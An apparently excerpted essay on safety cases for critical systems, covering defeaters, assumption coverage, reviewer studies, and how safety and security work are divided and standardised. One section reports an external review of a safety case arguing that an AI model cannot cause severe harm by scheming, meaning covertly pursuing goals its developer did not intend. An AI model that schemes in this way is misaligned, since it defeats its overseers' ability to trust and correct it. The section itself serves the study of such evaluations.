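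Assume-guarantee reasoning works only if the components cannot affect each other by any path the analysis left out. Ordinary operating systems and networks provide many such paths. The pump and the server could both behave as guaranteed while a faulty sensor floods the network with messages, or while a contractor's laptop sends the pump an order. Rushby therefore paired the method with partitioning, which restricts components to the permitted channels. An attacker will look for the paths the analysis omitted, so "there is no other path" becomes a security requirement, and the safety case needs evidence for it.

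### Attacking the argument

Once a draft of the safety case exists, reviewers can challenge it. *A New Approach to Creating Clear Safety Arguments*, by Hawkins, Kelly and colleagues, starts from gaps in knowledge that prevent complete confidence, which it calls assurance deficits. Suppose a test report supports a claim about the pump's software. The testers may have tried too few cases, tested a different version by mistake, or judged the results against a faulty list of correct answers. Each possibility is an assurance deficit until someone rules it out.

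Hawkins and colleagues find deficits systematically by marking the links in the diagram of the argument. A link may connect a claim to its subclaims, context or evidence, and in each case the author asserts that the connection is good enough. For every marked link, the author writes a short confidence argument, separate from the safety argument. In it, the author explains why a sceptic should believe the connection, shows that they have looked for the remaining uncertainties, and argues that these are too small to cause concern. Hawkins and colleagues keep the two arguments apart because mixing them tends to produce a large, rambling document in which omissions are easy to overlook.

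Reviewers can also use a deficit to decide where to look for counter-evidence, since the search could otherwise be endless. If nobody has analysed the pump's code for infinite loops, reviewers can ask how likely such an analysis would be to find one.

John Goodenough, Charles Weinstock and Ari Klein, of the Software Engineering Institute, took this further in a method called eliminative argumentation. Confidence in a claim comes from eliminating specific reasons to doubt it, called defeaters. *Evaluating the Effectiveness of GPT-4 Turbo in Creating Defeaters for Assurance Cases* (2024) describes the method's three types of defeater. Suppose a hospital claims that only its staff can reach the pump network, and cites a year of access logs with no outsiders in them.

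- A rebutting defeater is a reason why the claim may be false, for example that a contractor plugged in a laptop last month.
- An undermining defeater is a reason to distrust the evidence, for example that the logs omit devices connected by cable.
- An undercutting defeater is a flaw in the reasoning. Even perfect logs would show only that no outsider did connect, and the claim is that none could.

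Undercutting defeaters are probably the best way to expose hidden assumptions, because the missing step in the reasoning is usually the assumption. Reviewers try to eliminate each defeater, and may then doubt the elimination too, until they reach something nobody could reasonably question. Goodenough and colleagues report how many of the identified defeaters were eliminated, such as eight out of ten. This records the work done and shouldn't be read as a probability, because it counts trivial and serious defeaters equally and omits any that nobody raised.

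Bloomfield and Rushby (2020), in *Assurance 2.0*, build the search for defeaters into the safety case from the start. They want confidence to be "indefeasible", meaning that no credible doubt remains that could change the conclusion. *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* (2025) explains that their approach requires the team to refute each defeater or accept it openly as a residual doubt. Until the team has done this for every defeater, the case is incomplete and does not support its top claim. Reviewers may also write a counter-case, a structured argument for the opposite conclusion. Another method, from McMaster University, is to reread a safety case with malicious intent in mind.

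Somebody still has to decide which doubts are credible, and an author under pressure can fill a list with doubts that are easy to answer. *Defeater Cards* (2026) warns about such "confidence-inflating" defeaters. It proposes recording why the reviewer raised or dismissed each doubt, what they assumed in doing so, and how much damage the doubt could do to the argument. If a reviewer dismissed a doubt because the network was isolated, the record shows which doubt to reopen when monitoring in service finds a new connection. *Safety Case Templates for Autonomous Systems* (2021) points out that all safety engineers already question their own arguments. However, they often do so without writing anything down, so an assessor cannot check their reasoning.

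### How much one doubtful assumption costs

Some assumptions survive all this scrutiny without anyone being able to prove them. In 1992 David Powell, a computer scientist at the French laboratory LAAS-CNRS, proposed a way to account for them. Powell (2004), in *Matching Distributed System Models to Reality*, restates the idea, which he called assumption coverage: the probability that an assumption is true of the real system. Let F be a dangerous failure and X the assumption. Then

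P(F) = P(F | X) × P(X) + P(F | not X) × P(not X)

where P(F | X) means the chance of failure if the assumption holds. No probability is greater than 1, so

P(F) ≤ P(F | X) + P(not X)

Suppose a safety case shows that the chance of dangerous failure on a mission is 10⁻⁹ if assumption X is true, and the assessor is 99.9% sure of X. The chance that X is false is then 10⁻³. The strongest claim the case can support is therefore 10⁻⁹ + 10⁻³, or about 10⁻³, which is a million times worse than 10⁻⁹. Better equipment that reduced the 10⁻⁹ to 10⁻¹² would barely change the total.

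This is a worst case, and the real figure may be lower if the system would probably survive X being false. If it would fail on only one mission in 100 when X is false, the total falls to about 10⁻⁵. But using the lower figure requires evidence of how the system behaves when X is false, which a case built on X need not contain.

Powell's example uses redundant computers running in parallel. If a failing computer always just stops, two computers are enough to survive one failure and three are enough to survive two. If a failing computer may do anything, including sending different answers to different partners, it takes four computers to survive one failure and seven to survive two. Powell considered a 10-hour mission and computers that each fail once in five years on average.

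If 99% of failures are clean stops, a pair of computers fails on about 4.6 missions in a million, nearly always because one of them did something other than stop. Adding a third computer raises the rate to about 6.8 in a million, because one more machine can fail in that way. Four computers designed to tolerate any kind of failure fail on about 0.3 missions in a million. If only one failure in a million were something other than a clean stop, the ranking would reverse. The three computers would fail on less than 0.001 missions in a million and the pair on about 0.05, while the group of four would stay at about 0.3. A weaker assumption is more likely to be true, but it needs more hardware, which brings more failures.

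An engineer can make computers fail in a laboratory and estimate how often they stop cleanly. No comparable experiment can show that "no outsider can reach this network" holds with 99.9% probability, because attacks have no stable rate to measure. Copies of a product also share its flaws, so the assumption may fail across a whole fleet at once. An assessor who writes down 99.9% is reporting a feeling of confidence, and even that figure is far too low to support a claim of 10⁻⁹.

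Designers who expect intruders therefore try to assume less. MAFTIA, a European research project on Internet security that Powell describes, assumed that ordinary computers could fail in any way. It made stronger assumptions only about a small tamperproof component with its own protected channel. PADRE, a design for railway automation, dealt with physical faults, but its approach is also useful against jamming because its safety did not depend on the network delivering every message on time. Only its availability required the network to recover eventually.

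### What reviewers found in real safety cases

This effort is needed because the flaws are hard to catch in ordinary reviews. *LLMs as Judges* (Yu, Sivakumar and colleagues, 2025) explains why. A safety case for air traffic control may run to more than 500 pages and refer to nearly 400 other documents. Reviewers have to find the argument in all this material, and some end up commenting only on the presentation. People who write safety cases also tend to assume that reviewers know the system as well as they do, so they leave out what seems obvious to them.

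To test how sound real safety arguments are, Greenwell, Knight and colleagues found eight publicly available ones and chose three that people without specialist knowledge could follow (*A Taxonomy of Fallacies in System Safety Arguments*, 2006). Two of the researchers read each argument separately, marked the reasoning they thought faulty and then agreed on a list.

| Safety case | Reviewer A | Reviewer B | Agreed total | Found by both |
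|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reduced vertical spacing of aircraft over Europe | 15 | 18 | 29 | 4 |
| Radioactive waste store in Swiss clay | 3 | 0 | 2 | 0 |
| One air traffic organisation for Europe | 10 | 8 | 14 | 4 |

The reviewers later decided that one of the three supposed flaws in the waste case was valid reasoning. In the case for reduced spacing, the most common problem was evidence that did not support the claim it was meant to support. For example, the claim that flight crew training was valid had four premises, and three of them were only that someone had specified parts of the training.

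The most relevant flaw for accidental systems was in the third case. Its argument was that European airspace as a whole was safe because each area was, but this left out what happens when a controller hands an aircraft to a colleague in the next area. Both reviewers noticed this. The waste case, which they found the most convincing, had a different problem. It had to cover ten million years, and it relied on the assumption that people who might disturb the site would have roughly present-day technology. This assumption was explicit, but nobody can check it.

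The small overlap between reviewers is perhaps more worrying than the number of flaws. This is partly because the first case repeated one weak inference many times, and reviewer A stopped marking it after a few instances. But each reviewer also found two examples of ambiguous wording in that case, and none of them matched. Biologists estimate the size of an animal population from the sizes of two separate catches and the number of animals that appear in both. In the third case, the reviewers found 10 and 8 flaws, with 4 in common, so the same method gives 10 × 8 ÷ 4, or 20 flaws, against 14 on the agreed list. The method assumes that all flaws are equally easy to spot. Obvious flaws increase the overlap, which lowers the estimate, so the true number may well be higher, although an estimate based on four shared findings is very rough.

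The study has other limits. The reviewers expected to find fallacies, and two of the three cases were preliminary. For those two, the reviewers read only the diagrams, nine pages for one case and two for the other. They judged the reasoning and not the safety of the systems, which could be safe even if the arguments were bad.

### Nimrod and the objection about bias

Greenwell and colleagues used their findings and the philosophical literature to compile a list of 33 fallacies for reviewers to look for. They left out wishful thinking, reasonably assuming that nobody would write it into a safety argument, but it can influence an argument without appearing in it.

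In September 2006 a British Nimrod surveillance aircraft caught fire over Afghanistan shortly after mid-air refuelling, and all 14 people on board died. BAE Systems had prepared a safety case for the aircraft, with the defence company QinetiQ as independent adviser. Charles Haddon-Cave's *Nimrod Review* (2009) found that the safety case had missed the dangers that mattered. Over 40% of the hazards were still marked "open" and over 30% "unclassified" when the work finished. Haddon-Cave concluded that everyone involved had assumed the Nimrod was safe anyway, because the fleet had flown successfully for 30 years, and so the safety case only documented what they already believed.

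The Review recommended making the documents shorter, having the people who operate the system write them, and renaming them "risk cases". It is limited as evidence about safety cases in general, because an inquiry after an accident examines a case that failed, so it can't account for accidents that other cases may have prevented.

Nancy Leveson, a safety engineer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, thinks that having to argue that a system is safe leads to confirmation bias. People look for evidence that the system is safe and tend to overlook evidence that it isn't. She wants engineers to try to show that the system is unsafe.

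Supporters of safety cases mostly accept the diagnosis. Sandom would treat every safety claim as a tentative hypothesis until someone has seriously tried to disprove it. *Automating Semantic Analysis of System Assurance Cases using Goal-directed ASP* (2024) takes the Assurance 2.0 position that searching for defeaters and writing counter-cases reduces the bias. Another reply is that abandoning safety cases would not remove the bias. Rushby observed that the claims and arguments still exist under a prescriptive standard, but nobody writes them down, so it is hard to tell whether the evidence serves its purpose.

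The reply about defeaters is only convincing if the person searching wants to find some. Independence helps with that. In *Chasing the Black Swan*, Jones (2023) describes how Britain's Atomic Weapons Establishment has one group make the safety case for a nuclear warhead, a second challenge it, a third decide, and a fourth keep asking "what if" indefinitely. Jones admits that this can look like an unproductive overhead from a business point of view. It may be justified for warheads, but few makers of infusion pumps could afford it.

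It is still hard to say whether safety cases improve safety overall. Rinehart, Knight and Rowanhill (2015) collected twelve examples of safety cases in use across several industries and reviewed the methods for evaluating them. For a second report, *Understanding what it means for assurance cases to "work"* (2017), they surveyed more than 50 publications and interviewed nearly a dozen practitioners, then set out the evidence for and against seven claimed benefits. A survey of this kind can show why practitioners value safety cases, but it cannot compare accident rates with and without them.

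Prescriptive standards are in no better position. Holloway and Johnson wrote in *Reducing Our Ignorance* that, for any given standard, one can probably find a respected expert who thinks compliance justifies no confidence at all and another who thinks it justifies confidence beyond reasonable doubt. They called for retrospective studies of what has worked in practice, but noted that companies have legal and business reasons to keep secret how they satisfy the standards.

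### Recent reviews by people and by language models

In April 2026, Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues published an unusually well documented review, *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case*. They examined a case that Google DeepMind had published for its AI model Gemini 2.5 Pro. DeepMind argued that the model could not cause severe harm by scheming, which means covertly pursuing goals that its developer did not intend. It said a model would need both awareness of its own situation and the stealth of a top human expert to cause such harm, and that tests showed Gemini lacked these abilities.

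Six reviewers each worked about one day a week for three months, or roughly four person-months. They first read the case separately and noted their concerns. Then they checked its scope and logic, worked out for themselves how the model might cause harm, weighed the evidence and wrote three counter-cases.

They found several unstated conditions that the case needed. It did not define severe harm. It did not specify whether "internal deployment" meant a few teams or all of Google's about 185,000 employees, or whether the "model" included the tools connected to it. It also relied on the premise that people under ordinary oversight cannot cause severe harm, with little evidence beyond an analogy.

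The reviewers countered that premise with the 2024 CrowdStrike outage and a faulty 2012 software release at the trading firm Knight Capital, two accidents that required no stealth. The Knight Capital release sent more than four million orders to the market in 45 minutes and lost the firm over $460 million. That loss is below the $1 billion threshold the reviewers had chosen for severe harm, so CrowdStrike is the stronger counterexample.

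This is good evidence that outsiders can find important gaps in a carefully written case. It is weaker evidence for the method, because there was only one case, nobody knows how many flaws it contained, and Bloomfield helped invent the framework the reviewers used. Two of the reviewers also tried a formal way of weighing evidence, by asking how much more likely each result would be if the claim were true than if it were false. They found the exercise valuable but its outputs not directly useful. The advice that reviewers should form their own views before discussing them fits well with the small overlap that Greenwell and colleagues observed.

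Four person-months is a lot of work for one published argument, which explains the interest in automation. In *Automatically Detecting Fallacies in System Safety Arguments*, Yuan, Manandhar and colleagues (2016) gave the cost of expert reviewers as a reason to automate. More recent attempts use large language models, and *CoDefeater* (2024) examined how well these models find defeaters in two case studies.

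Graydon and Lehman (2025) reviewed this research for NASA in *Examining Proposed Uses of LLMs to Produce or Assess Assurance Arguments*. They found 14 works, eight of which described a test of whether the idea was effective. In some tests, a model answered questions about notation, although the answers are in manuals on the Internet. Others checked whether it could reproduce what people had already written. In one, a model had to find defeaters for 58 propositions about the Large Hadron Collider, and it fully matched more than half of the known ones. But the examples came from papers published before the models' training ended, so a model might have memorized them. They were also far smaller than a real safety case. Graydon and Lehman concluded that nobody had yet shown that the tools were effective.

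Later that year Yu and colleagues turned established review criteria into formal rules and asked four models to apply them to assurance cases from healthcare, the car industry and computing. DeepSeek-R1 did best, followed by GPT-4.1. The models found and described some real problems, but they also invented some, and many of their comments were too general to be useful. The study measured whether the reviews were coherent, useful and informative, but not what share of the flaws they caught.

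All four models date from 2024 or early 2025, and models have improved a lot since, so we can infer little from their error rates about what a model could do in late 2026. *Automating Quality Assessment with NLP of LLM-Generated Defeaters* (2026) looks for automatic ways to judge the quality of the doubts that models raise.

Better models would still need to be compared with simpler aids. Graydon and Lehman point out that an engineer with a good checklist of common defeaters might do as well as one supervising a model. Supervising is also different from reviewing, and it may tempt people to skip the thinking that makes a review worthwhile. Researchers could test this by planting known flaws in a full-size safety case and giving it to some reviewers with a model, some with a checklist and some with neither.

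## Deciding how to divide safety work from security work

Suppose reviewers of the infusion pump's safety case have written down its assumption that no outsider can reach the pump network. Someone now has to make it true and produce evidence for it. The safety engineers may not know how to secure a network, and the security engineers may not know that a patient's dose depends on this one. A white paper from BSI, the British standards body, warns that when the two disciplines develop separately, people can overlook a danger or assume it belongs to the other discipline. An assumption can therefore stay unchecked even after both teams know about it.

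An organisation can keep safety and security work separate, merge the two, or use co-assurance, in which they stay separate but exchange defined information at agreed points.

### Separation

In *On the relationship of hazards and threats in railway signaling*, Braband and Seemann (2012) argued for separating safety and security concerns as far as possible. Both worked for Siemens, which builds signalling systems. They found that the disciplines differ substantially in how they analyse risk, and even in how they define their goals. Because attacks have no failure rate, a single procedure would suit at least one discipline badly.

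The disciplines also update software at different rates. Safety engineers are reluctant to change software that an assessor has approved. Braband and Schäbe (2021) call this "golden" code in *Safety vs. Security*. Security software such as a virus checker may need an update every day.

Certification is a more commercial reason to separate safety from security. If a signalling safety case describes one version of a firewall in detail, every update to the firewall could reopen the case. If the case requires only that something block all but the permitted messages, the railway can replace the firewall without changing most of the argument. Braband and Seemann also hoped that railways could buy ordinary security products that were already certified, instead of creating their own certification scheme. Braband's later essay, *Safety vs. Security* (2023), again defends the separation of concerns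 as a good strategy for safety-critical systems. The German railway company Deutsche Bahn has designed its new signalling in a similar way, according to *A Security Architecture for Railway Signalling*.

Engineers noticed early that separating safety work from security work causes problems. *The Integration of Safety and Security Requirements* (Eames and Moffett, 1999) examines the requirements for an air traffic control system and identifies four main obstacles to reconciling the two kinds of work. The analysts used different models of the system and structured their documentation differently. The safety and security requirements also affected each other, yet they were developed in isolation.

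Using different models for safety and security is a bigger obstacle than it may seem. If the safety model shows aircraft, radar and controllers, and the security model shows servers and user accounts, nobody can tell from the documents which account an intruder would need to change an aircraft's position on a controller's screen. Merging the disciplines doesn't avoid this problem, because a merged team would first have to agree on one model.

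### Integration

Bloomfield, Netkachova and Stroud summarised the case for integrating safety and security in the slogan "if it's not secure, it's not safe". In a 2016 article, Bloomfield and colleagues distinguish safety, which protects the environment from the system, from security, which protects the system from the environment. They think it is becoming infeasible to treat the two as separate disciplines, each with its own standards and culture, and that a safety case is unconvincing if it ignores security.

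Their main technical reason is that an attack may defeat several safety barriers at once. Suppose a chemical plant has an alarm for high pressure and an automatic shutdown in case the operators do not respond. Safety analysts count these as two barriers. If technicians adjust both from the same laptop, an attacker who takes over the laptop can silence the alarm, disable the shutdown and then raise the pressure. Security analysts may list the laptop as one moderately important computer. Each analysis is correct, but someone has to read both to see the danger.

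Real attackers combine their methods. On 23 December 2015, intruders disconnected 30 substations in Ukraine, cutting off power to 80,000 customers. According to Bloomfield and colleagues, the attackers also wiped computers at the power companies and blocked the phone systems that people would normally use to report a fault.

Integration may also save money. Customers do not want to pay twice for assurance, and a conflict that emerges late can force a team to redesign the system. Bloomfield and colleagues give examples of work the disciplines can share. One is Hazop, a study in which a group goes through a design and asks what would happen if, for example, each flow were too high, late or missing. If the group includes security specialists and uses some extra prompts, it can also ask what would happen if someone forged the flow. Another is static analysis, which looks for errors in a program's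 source code without running it. Both disciplines need the results, because judging whether an error matters requires knowing who could exploit it and what would happen next.

The blog post *no safety without cyber security* (microkerneldude, 2020) goes further and argues that safety must be treated as a security problem in any system with a significant amount of software. Its example is a car with separate networks for critical controls and entertainment. Some devices connect to both, so an intruder who breaks into the entertainment network can reach the controls through one of them. This is a good reason to examine those devices, but safety work also includes tasks that security methods can't do, such as predicting when brake pads will wear out.

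None of these authors compares similar projects run under different arrangements, so the dispute rests on reasoning and professional experience.

### Co-assurance

Nikita Johnson and Tim Kelly of the University of York developed the Safety-Security Assurance Framework as an alternative. Johnson (2020) calls the framework's principle "independent co-assurance" in *Assuring Safety and Security*. Safety and security each keep their own methods and experts, and exchange the information they need from each other at synchronisation points.

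The framework's technical risk model handles this exchange in five steps. The teams first agree on goals, terms and synchronisation points. They then model each discipline's process, and after that its argument. Next, they link items in the safety documents to related items in the security documents. Finally, they update the model as new information arrives.

Johnson applied this process to an insulin pump. A link might connect the hazard of an overdose to a vulnerability, such as the pump accepting a radio command without checking the sender. If the security team later learns that the vulnerability has become easier to exploit, it can follow the link to the safety claim that needs another look. Without the link, the team might record a change in security risk without telling anyone.

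A second part of the framework, the socio-technical model, deals with people and organisations. Johnson found that unclear responsibilities, inadequate processes for accepting risk and a lack of legal, regulatory and organisational support hinder co-assurance. Correctly linking a vulnerability to a hazard achieves little if nobody at the meeting has the authority to delay a release. The framework therefore includes one argument about risks that arise between safety and security, and another about whether the organisation gives grounds for confidence in the work on those risks.

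Johnson partially evaluated the framework through case studies. Besides medical pumps, these included the safety and security principles of Britain's nuclear regulator, the synchronisation points for a European signalling project called EULYNX, and links between a safety standard and a security standard. Johnson concluded that the framework had "some utility" for modelling relationships between the disciplines and for finding organisational gaps. This modest result comes from the framework's own developer. It doesn't show whether teams that use the framework miss fewer hazards than other teams, or whether they keep the links up to date after the project and its funding end.

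### Separate work, shared requirements

Separating safety work from security work and integrating them are similar in what they would put in the safety case. In 2017, Braband proposed separating the disciplines by moving safety-related security requirements, those whose breach could cause or contribute to a hazard, into the safety process and the safety case. The security team would keep everything else.

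One requirement for a signalling system might be that only authorised staff can change the table of permitted routes. A breach could send two trains onto the same track, so the safety case has to include this requirement. Another might be that customers' personal data stay confidential. Braband gives loss of reputation after a data breach as an example of a risk that is not safety-related but needs its own security requirements. Security engineers can use their own methods to meet both requirements, but the safety case needs evidence only for the first.

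Safety and security work can therefore stay separate even when the safety case includes security requirements. Braband is mostly concerned with who does the analysis and how products are certified, and Bloomfield and colleagues with what a safety case must cover. The *Rail Code of Practice for Security-Informed Safety*, from Britain's National Protective Security Authority, divides the work almost as Braband does, although two of its four technical authors, Bloomfield and Stroud, favour integration. It covers security threats to safety, but leaves out confidentiality, privacy and theft where they are not directly related to safety.

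How to sort the requirements remains in dispute, and it is harder than the two examples suggest. NPSA warns that attackers may first break into a system with no direct safety role, such as passenger Wi-Fi, and then move on to other parts of the railway. Stolen design documents could give an attacker the information needed to cause an accident, even though the theft looks like a matter of confidentiality. A team that asks only whether a breach would immediately endanger someone will misclassify the requirements for protecting both the Wi-Fi and the documents.

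Availability requirements are also difficult to assign. Braband would normally give them only the lowest security level, because he sees little safety impact from them in signalling. Trains can usually stop safely. *Railroads as Cyber-Physical Systems* (Athar, Kamal and colleagues, 2026) recounts a 2023 attack in Poland in which attackers reportedly halted trains by broadcasting commands over a radio system that did not check who had sent them. The attack disrupted the railway, but it left the trains in the state that designers choose as safe. When a pump stops delivering an essential drug, the patient is in danger. The same availability requirement can therefore belong in the pump's safety case but not in the railway's.

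Dividing the work is not entirely straightforward even for railways, because designing systems to stop when something goes wrong makes denial-of-service attacks relatively easy, as Bloomfield and colleagues point out. Athar and colleagues conclude that safety and cybersecurity "have to be argued together", partly because an attack can trigger a safe stop and still paralyse a whole network. Anyone who leaves a security requirement out of the safety case is assuming that a breach of it cannot affect safety. The safety case should state that assumption and the reason for it, or dividing the requirements will itself create hidden assumptions.

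### Conflicts that someone has to settle

Some security measures make a system less safe, and some safety measures make it less secure. Under any of the three arrangements, someone has to notice these conflicts and decide what to do about them. In *Towards the Resolution of Safety and Security Conflicts*, Menon and Vidalis classify such conflicts by stage of a system's life, from requirements to maintenance, with separate entries for risk assessment. They don't expect every conflict to arise in every system, and offer the list as a prompt for further analysis.

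A hospital may want every nurse to log in before changing a pump's settings, and may lock the pump after several wrong passwords. But if a patient reacts badly to the drug, the nurse needs to stop the pump immediately. One solution is to let anyone stop the pump but require a login to start it or raise the rate. This works for a painkiller but is dangerous for a drug that keeps up a patient's blood pressure, because a visitor could stop the pump with one press. For such a drug, the hospital might add a loud alarm at the nurses' station, or let staff override the login and review each override afterwards. The right choice depends on the drug, so security engineers cannot make it without the hazard analysis. The nearest entry in Menon and Vidalis's taxonomy concerns allow lists, which specify who or what may use a system. Security engineers expect to update these lists continually, but safety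 engineers treat each update as a software change that needs an impact assessment.

**Frozen code and patching.** Safety engineers have to revalidate a patched system with a rigour that matches how critical it is, while security engineers want the patch installed before someone exploits the flaw. If a supplier issues a patch every month and revalidation takes four months, the system in service always lacks roughly the last four patches, and attackers can study those patches to find the flaws it still has. Menon and Vidalis note that the problem starts before the system is in use, because safety standards discourage changes to development tools. An attacker who knows that nobody will patch those tools for several years has a good target. Braband and Schäbe think the solution is mainly to design the system so that the approved safety software is in one part and the software that needs patching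 is in another.

**Openness and secrecy.** Safety culture encourages people to share what they learn from accidents and near misses, but sharing details of a security incident can help someone attack another system with the same flaw. NPSA therefore wants security-informed safety analyses handled more confidentially than is usual in safety work. A team could put its conclusions and their conditions in the safety case and keep the detailed evidence in a restricted report, but this would hide the evidence from most of the reviewers who might find a flaw in it. At least one person who understands the hazards needs permission to read both documents, and the safety case should record that they have done so.

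Other conflicts appear during an attack. Security staff may want to switch off a compromised computer and restore a backup, but the safety design may rely on the system losing functions gradually. They may also let an attack continue to learn about the attacker, whereas safety engineers see no benefit in letting harm continue. Redundancy causes disagreement at the design stage. Safety engineers like a backup to use different components from the primary, but that means more suppliers, each of which gives an attacker another way in.

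At least one entry in the taxonomy is doubtful. It contrasts the British duty to reduce safety risks in proportion to the benefit with cybersecurity rules that supposedly don't explicitly require proportionality. Yet Menon and Vidalis themselves say that operators of essential services must take "appropriate and proportionate" security measures.

Menon and Vidalis suggest resolving conflicts through defence in depth, or overlapping layers of protection. If a team decides a conflict in favour of safety, it adds another layer to address the resulting security weakness, and vice versa. For instance, a railway that cannot patch a controller quickly might put a filter in front of it. The approach is sensible, but they left a case study of it to future work. An added layer can also introduce a shared dependency, as the CrowdStrike outage demonstrated. They also warn in their taxonomy that a deliberate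 attacker can undermine the protection that diverse systems provide against accidents, so the team has to check that one attack could not remove both the old layer and the new one.

### Choosing an arrangement

How to divide the work depends mainly on how closely the safety and security functions are linked, how often each changes and how many organisations are involved. The table is based on arguments in the papers and is more a starting point than a tested rule.

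| Arrangement | Conditions that favour it | Main danger |
|---|---|---|
| Separation | Stable safety functions, few connections to other systems, certified security products available | Each team assumes that the other has dealt with a problem |
| Integration | A new design, one organisation, safety and security functions in the same software | Frequent security changes keep reopening the safety case |
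| Co-assurance | Several organisations or regulators, a long service life, frequent security changes | Meetings take place but nobody acts on the information |

A small pump manufacturer might sensibly have one team do both safety and security work, provided someone on it knows security. A national railway with dozens of suppliers would struggle to do that, but it can still hold joint hazard studies. A project may therefore use integrated methods for some tasks within a co-assurance arrangement.

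### What standards and codes choose

Braband and Schäbe describe the mantra of CLC/TS 50701, the European railway cybersecurity specification, as keeping safety and security "separated as much as possible but coordinated well". This is close to co-assurance in practice. Another European railway standard, EN 50129, makes some contact between the disciplines compulsory. According to NPSA, its 2018 edition requires the safety case to describe how the team evaluated IT security threats to safety-related functions and protected those functions against them.

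Schlehuber, who led the group that wrote CLC/TS 50701, explains in *Hands-On CLC/TS 50701* (2023) that a project usually has only a few high-level security requirements related to safety. For each one, a separate document called the cybersecurity case shows that the system meets it, meets it under stated assumptions, or meets it partially and needs compensating measures. The project passes these assumptions on to the system's users as security-related application conditions, which they must satisfy. The safety case refers to the cybersecurity report.

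Schlehuber adds that engineers can update the cybersecurity case without changing the safety case. This is the scheme's main attraction, but it works only while the updated cybersecurity case still supports the same claims under the same conditions. Suppose a new version adds the condition that maintenance staff replace the encryption keys every year. The safety case now depends on a task that the people who wrote it have never heard of, even though its text is unchanged and its reference still leads to a valid document.

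CENELEC's *Railway applications* (2023) is the current edition of CLC/TS 50701, replacing the withdrawn 2021 edition. An international successor, IEC 63452, is late. Benoliel (2023) gave July 2025 as the planned date for the finished standard, but by that month the committee had only just prepared a draft for national bodies to vote on. The draft was open for public comment in Germany in the summer of 2026 (DIN, *Railway applications*, 2026). That September, engineers were trying it out on a driverless monorail in Santiago de los Caballeros, in the Dominican Republic, according to Nugent's *Sam Sherwood-Hale spoke to Jorge Aldegunde* (2026). The European publication date is now 15 February 2027.

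The draft, IEC's *Railway applications* (2025), keeps the same division. It requires a cybersecurity case and calls for the project to manage the interaction with the safety team. Its rule that cybersecurity must not adversely affect essential functions is directly relevant to the nurse locked out of a pump, although the standard is for railways. IEC states that the document gives guidance on how cybersecurity and safety relate but places no constraints on the safety case. A railway could therefore follow it carefully and still have a safety case that omits a security requirement, unless applying EN 50129 or an assessor's review reveals the omission.

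In 2019 the IEC published a framework for industrial plant as a technical report, IEC TR 63069. It also keeps safety and security distinct, and recommends that the measures for one not weaken the measures for the other.

The British rail code sets a higher standard for the safety case itself, which should provide assurance that the organisation has adequately managed security threats to safety. The code allows separate safety and security teams, but NPSA recommends that they cooperate, for example through a joint review at a suitable point in the design. It generally gives safety precedence over security, unless the risks of an insecure system are too great. Many of the difficult cases fall under that exception, so the rule alone will not settle them. Under the code, organisations should also record each conflict, what they decided and why. A later reviewer can then check whether the reason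 still holds, for example when the hospital starts using the pump for a different drug.

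## Deriving the security requirements that safety depends on

Once a project has decided who does the security work, it has to write down what that work must achieve. A usable requirement states what to protect and how capable an attacker the protection must withstand. "No outsider can reach the pump network" is a start, but it doesn't specify how capable those outsiders are. A password and a locked cupboard will keep out a bored visitor, but not a well-funded team that has bought the same pump and studied it for a year.

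To decide how strong a protection must be, safety engineers typically estimate how often a hazard would occur without it and multiply that frequency by the harm. They then choose a safety integrity level (SIL) that reduces this risk to a tolerable level. Many security standards use the same calculation, with "likelihood" in place of frequency.

### Why frequency times severity does not carry over

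Ladkin's *The Notion of Security Risk* gives the example of a device that cuts off the electricity in a large building when current leaks to earth. Suppose experience shows that such a device malfunctions once a year, and the safety analysis accepts this. An intruder then gets in through a smart meter and reprograms the device to malfunction. Staff reset it, and the next day the intruder does it again. The hazard now occurs daily, although the original estimate was correct and the hardware hasn't changed.

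The analyst cannot simply substitute the higher frequency, because nobody knows whether there will be an intruder. Ladkin describes five levels between a flaw in the software and harm from an attack:

1. Nobody knows about the flaw. It causes harm only when the triggering conditions happen to arise, so a frequency makes sense.
2. Somebody knows about the flaw, but there is no known way to exploit it.
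3. An exploit exists, and its owner can sell it or give it away.
4. There is also a way to get the exploit into this particular system.
5. The exploit is in the system and only has to run.

An attack that needs no change to the system, such as flooding it with messages, is possible from level 3. At the upper levels, the outcome depends mostly on people's motives. Ladkin asks how probable it is that someone holding an exploit has just quarrelled with a lover and wants to wreck something. The proposed alternative to estimating probability is a "possibilistic" measure, which combines the severity of the hazard with the level the flaw has reached. It shows how few barriers remain, without estimating how often anyone will get past them.

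Recording a level is more honest than inventing a probability, but an attacker who finds a flaw may keep it secret. An analyst could then record level 2, or nothing, for a flaw that has reached level 5.

Multiplying likelihood by severity also treats the two as independent, which they are not if attackers choose their targets. *Risk analysis beyond vulnerability and resilience* (2019) compares two attackers in a model of ten cities with very unequal expected losses. One attacks the most valuable undefended city and the other attacks at random. On the paper's measure of how much defence helps, the system scored 53% on average against the first attacker and less than 9% against the second. A defender can predict where a deliberate attacker will strike and protect those places. For a safety case, this suggests starting with the worst hazards, however unlikely they would be as accidents.

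Security analysts often define risk as threat × vulnerability × criticality. *Formalized Risk Assessment for Safety and Security* (2017) argues that this fits inside the safety definition of risk, so the two fields don't need different measures. Threat and vulnerability together take the place of probability, much as environmental safety already allows for causes outside the system. The two formulas do have the same form, but past attacks are a less reliable guide to future ones than past floods are, because attackers look for weak points.

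### A formula that failed its vote

In 2015 the committee responsible for IEC 62443 circulated a draft of part 3-2, on risk assessment, which included a formula for turning risk into a security level. An analyst would rate the likelihood of a threat from 1 (remote) to 5 (certain) and its impact from 1 (trivial) to 5 (critical), then multiply the two. The draft took a score of 4 as tolerable. It set the target level as

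SL = (likelihood × impact) ÷ 4 − ¼, rounded down, with a maximum of 4.

Braband (2016), in *Why 2 times 2 ain't necessarily 4*, took the formula apart. A risk of 16 gives 4 − ¼, or 3.75, which rounds down to level 3. A risk of 17 gives 4.25 − ¼, or exactly 4, and therefore level 4. Yet both scores fall in the highest risk category of the draft's own matrix. (No two whole numbers from 1 to 5 multiply to 17, so the next score an analyst could actually reach is 20, which also gives level 4.) The complete results are:

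| Likelihood × impact | Target security level |
|---|---|
| 1 to 4 | 0 (no protection) |
| 5 to 8 | 1 |
| 9 to 12 | 2 |
| 13 to 16 | 3 |
| 17 to 25 | 4 |

The bottom of the table is more worrying for safety than the top. An attack with "major" impact and "remote" likelihood scores 4, so the system needs no protection against it. If the impact is "critical", the score is 5 and the system needs only level 1, which covers slips and casual interference. The formula therefore permits very weak protection against the worst accidents if the analysts believe an attack is unlikely, and that belief is their least reliable input.

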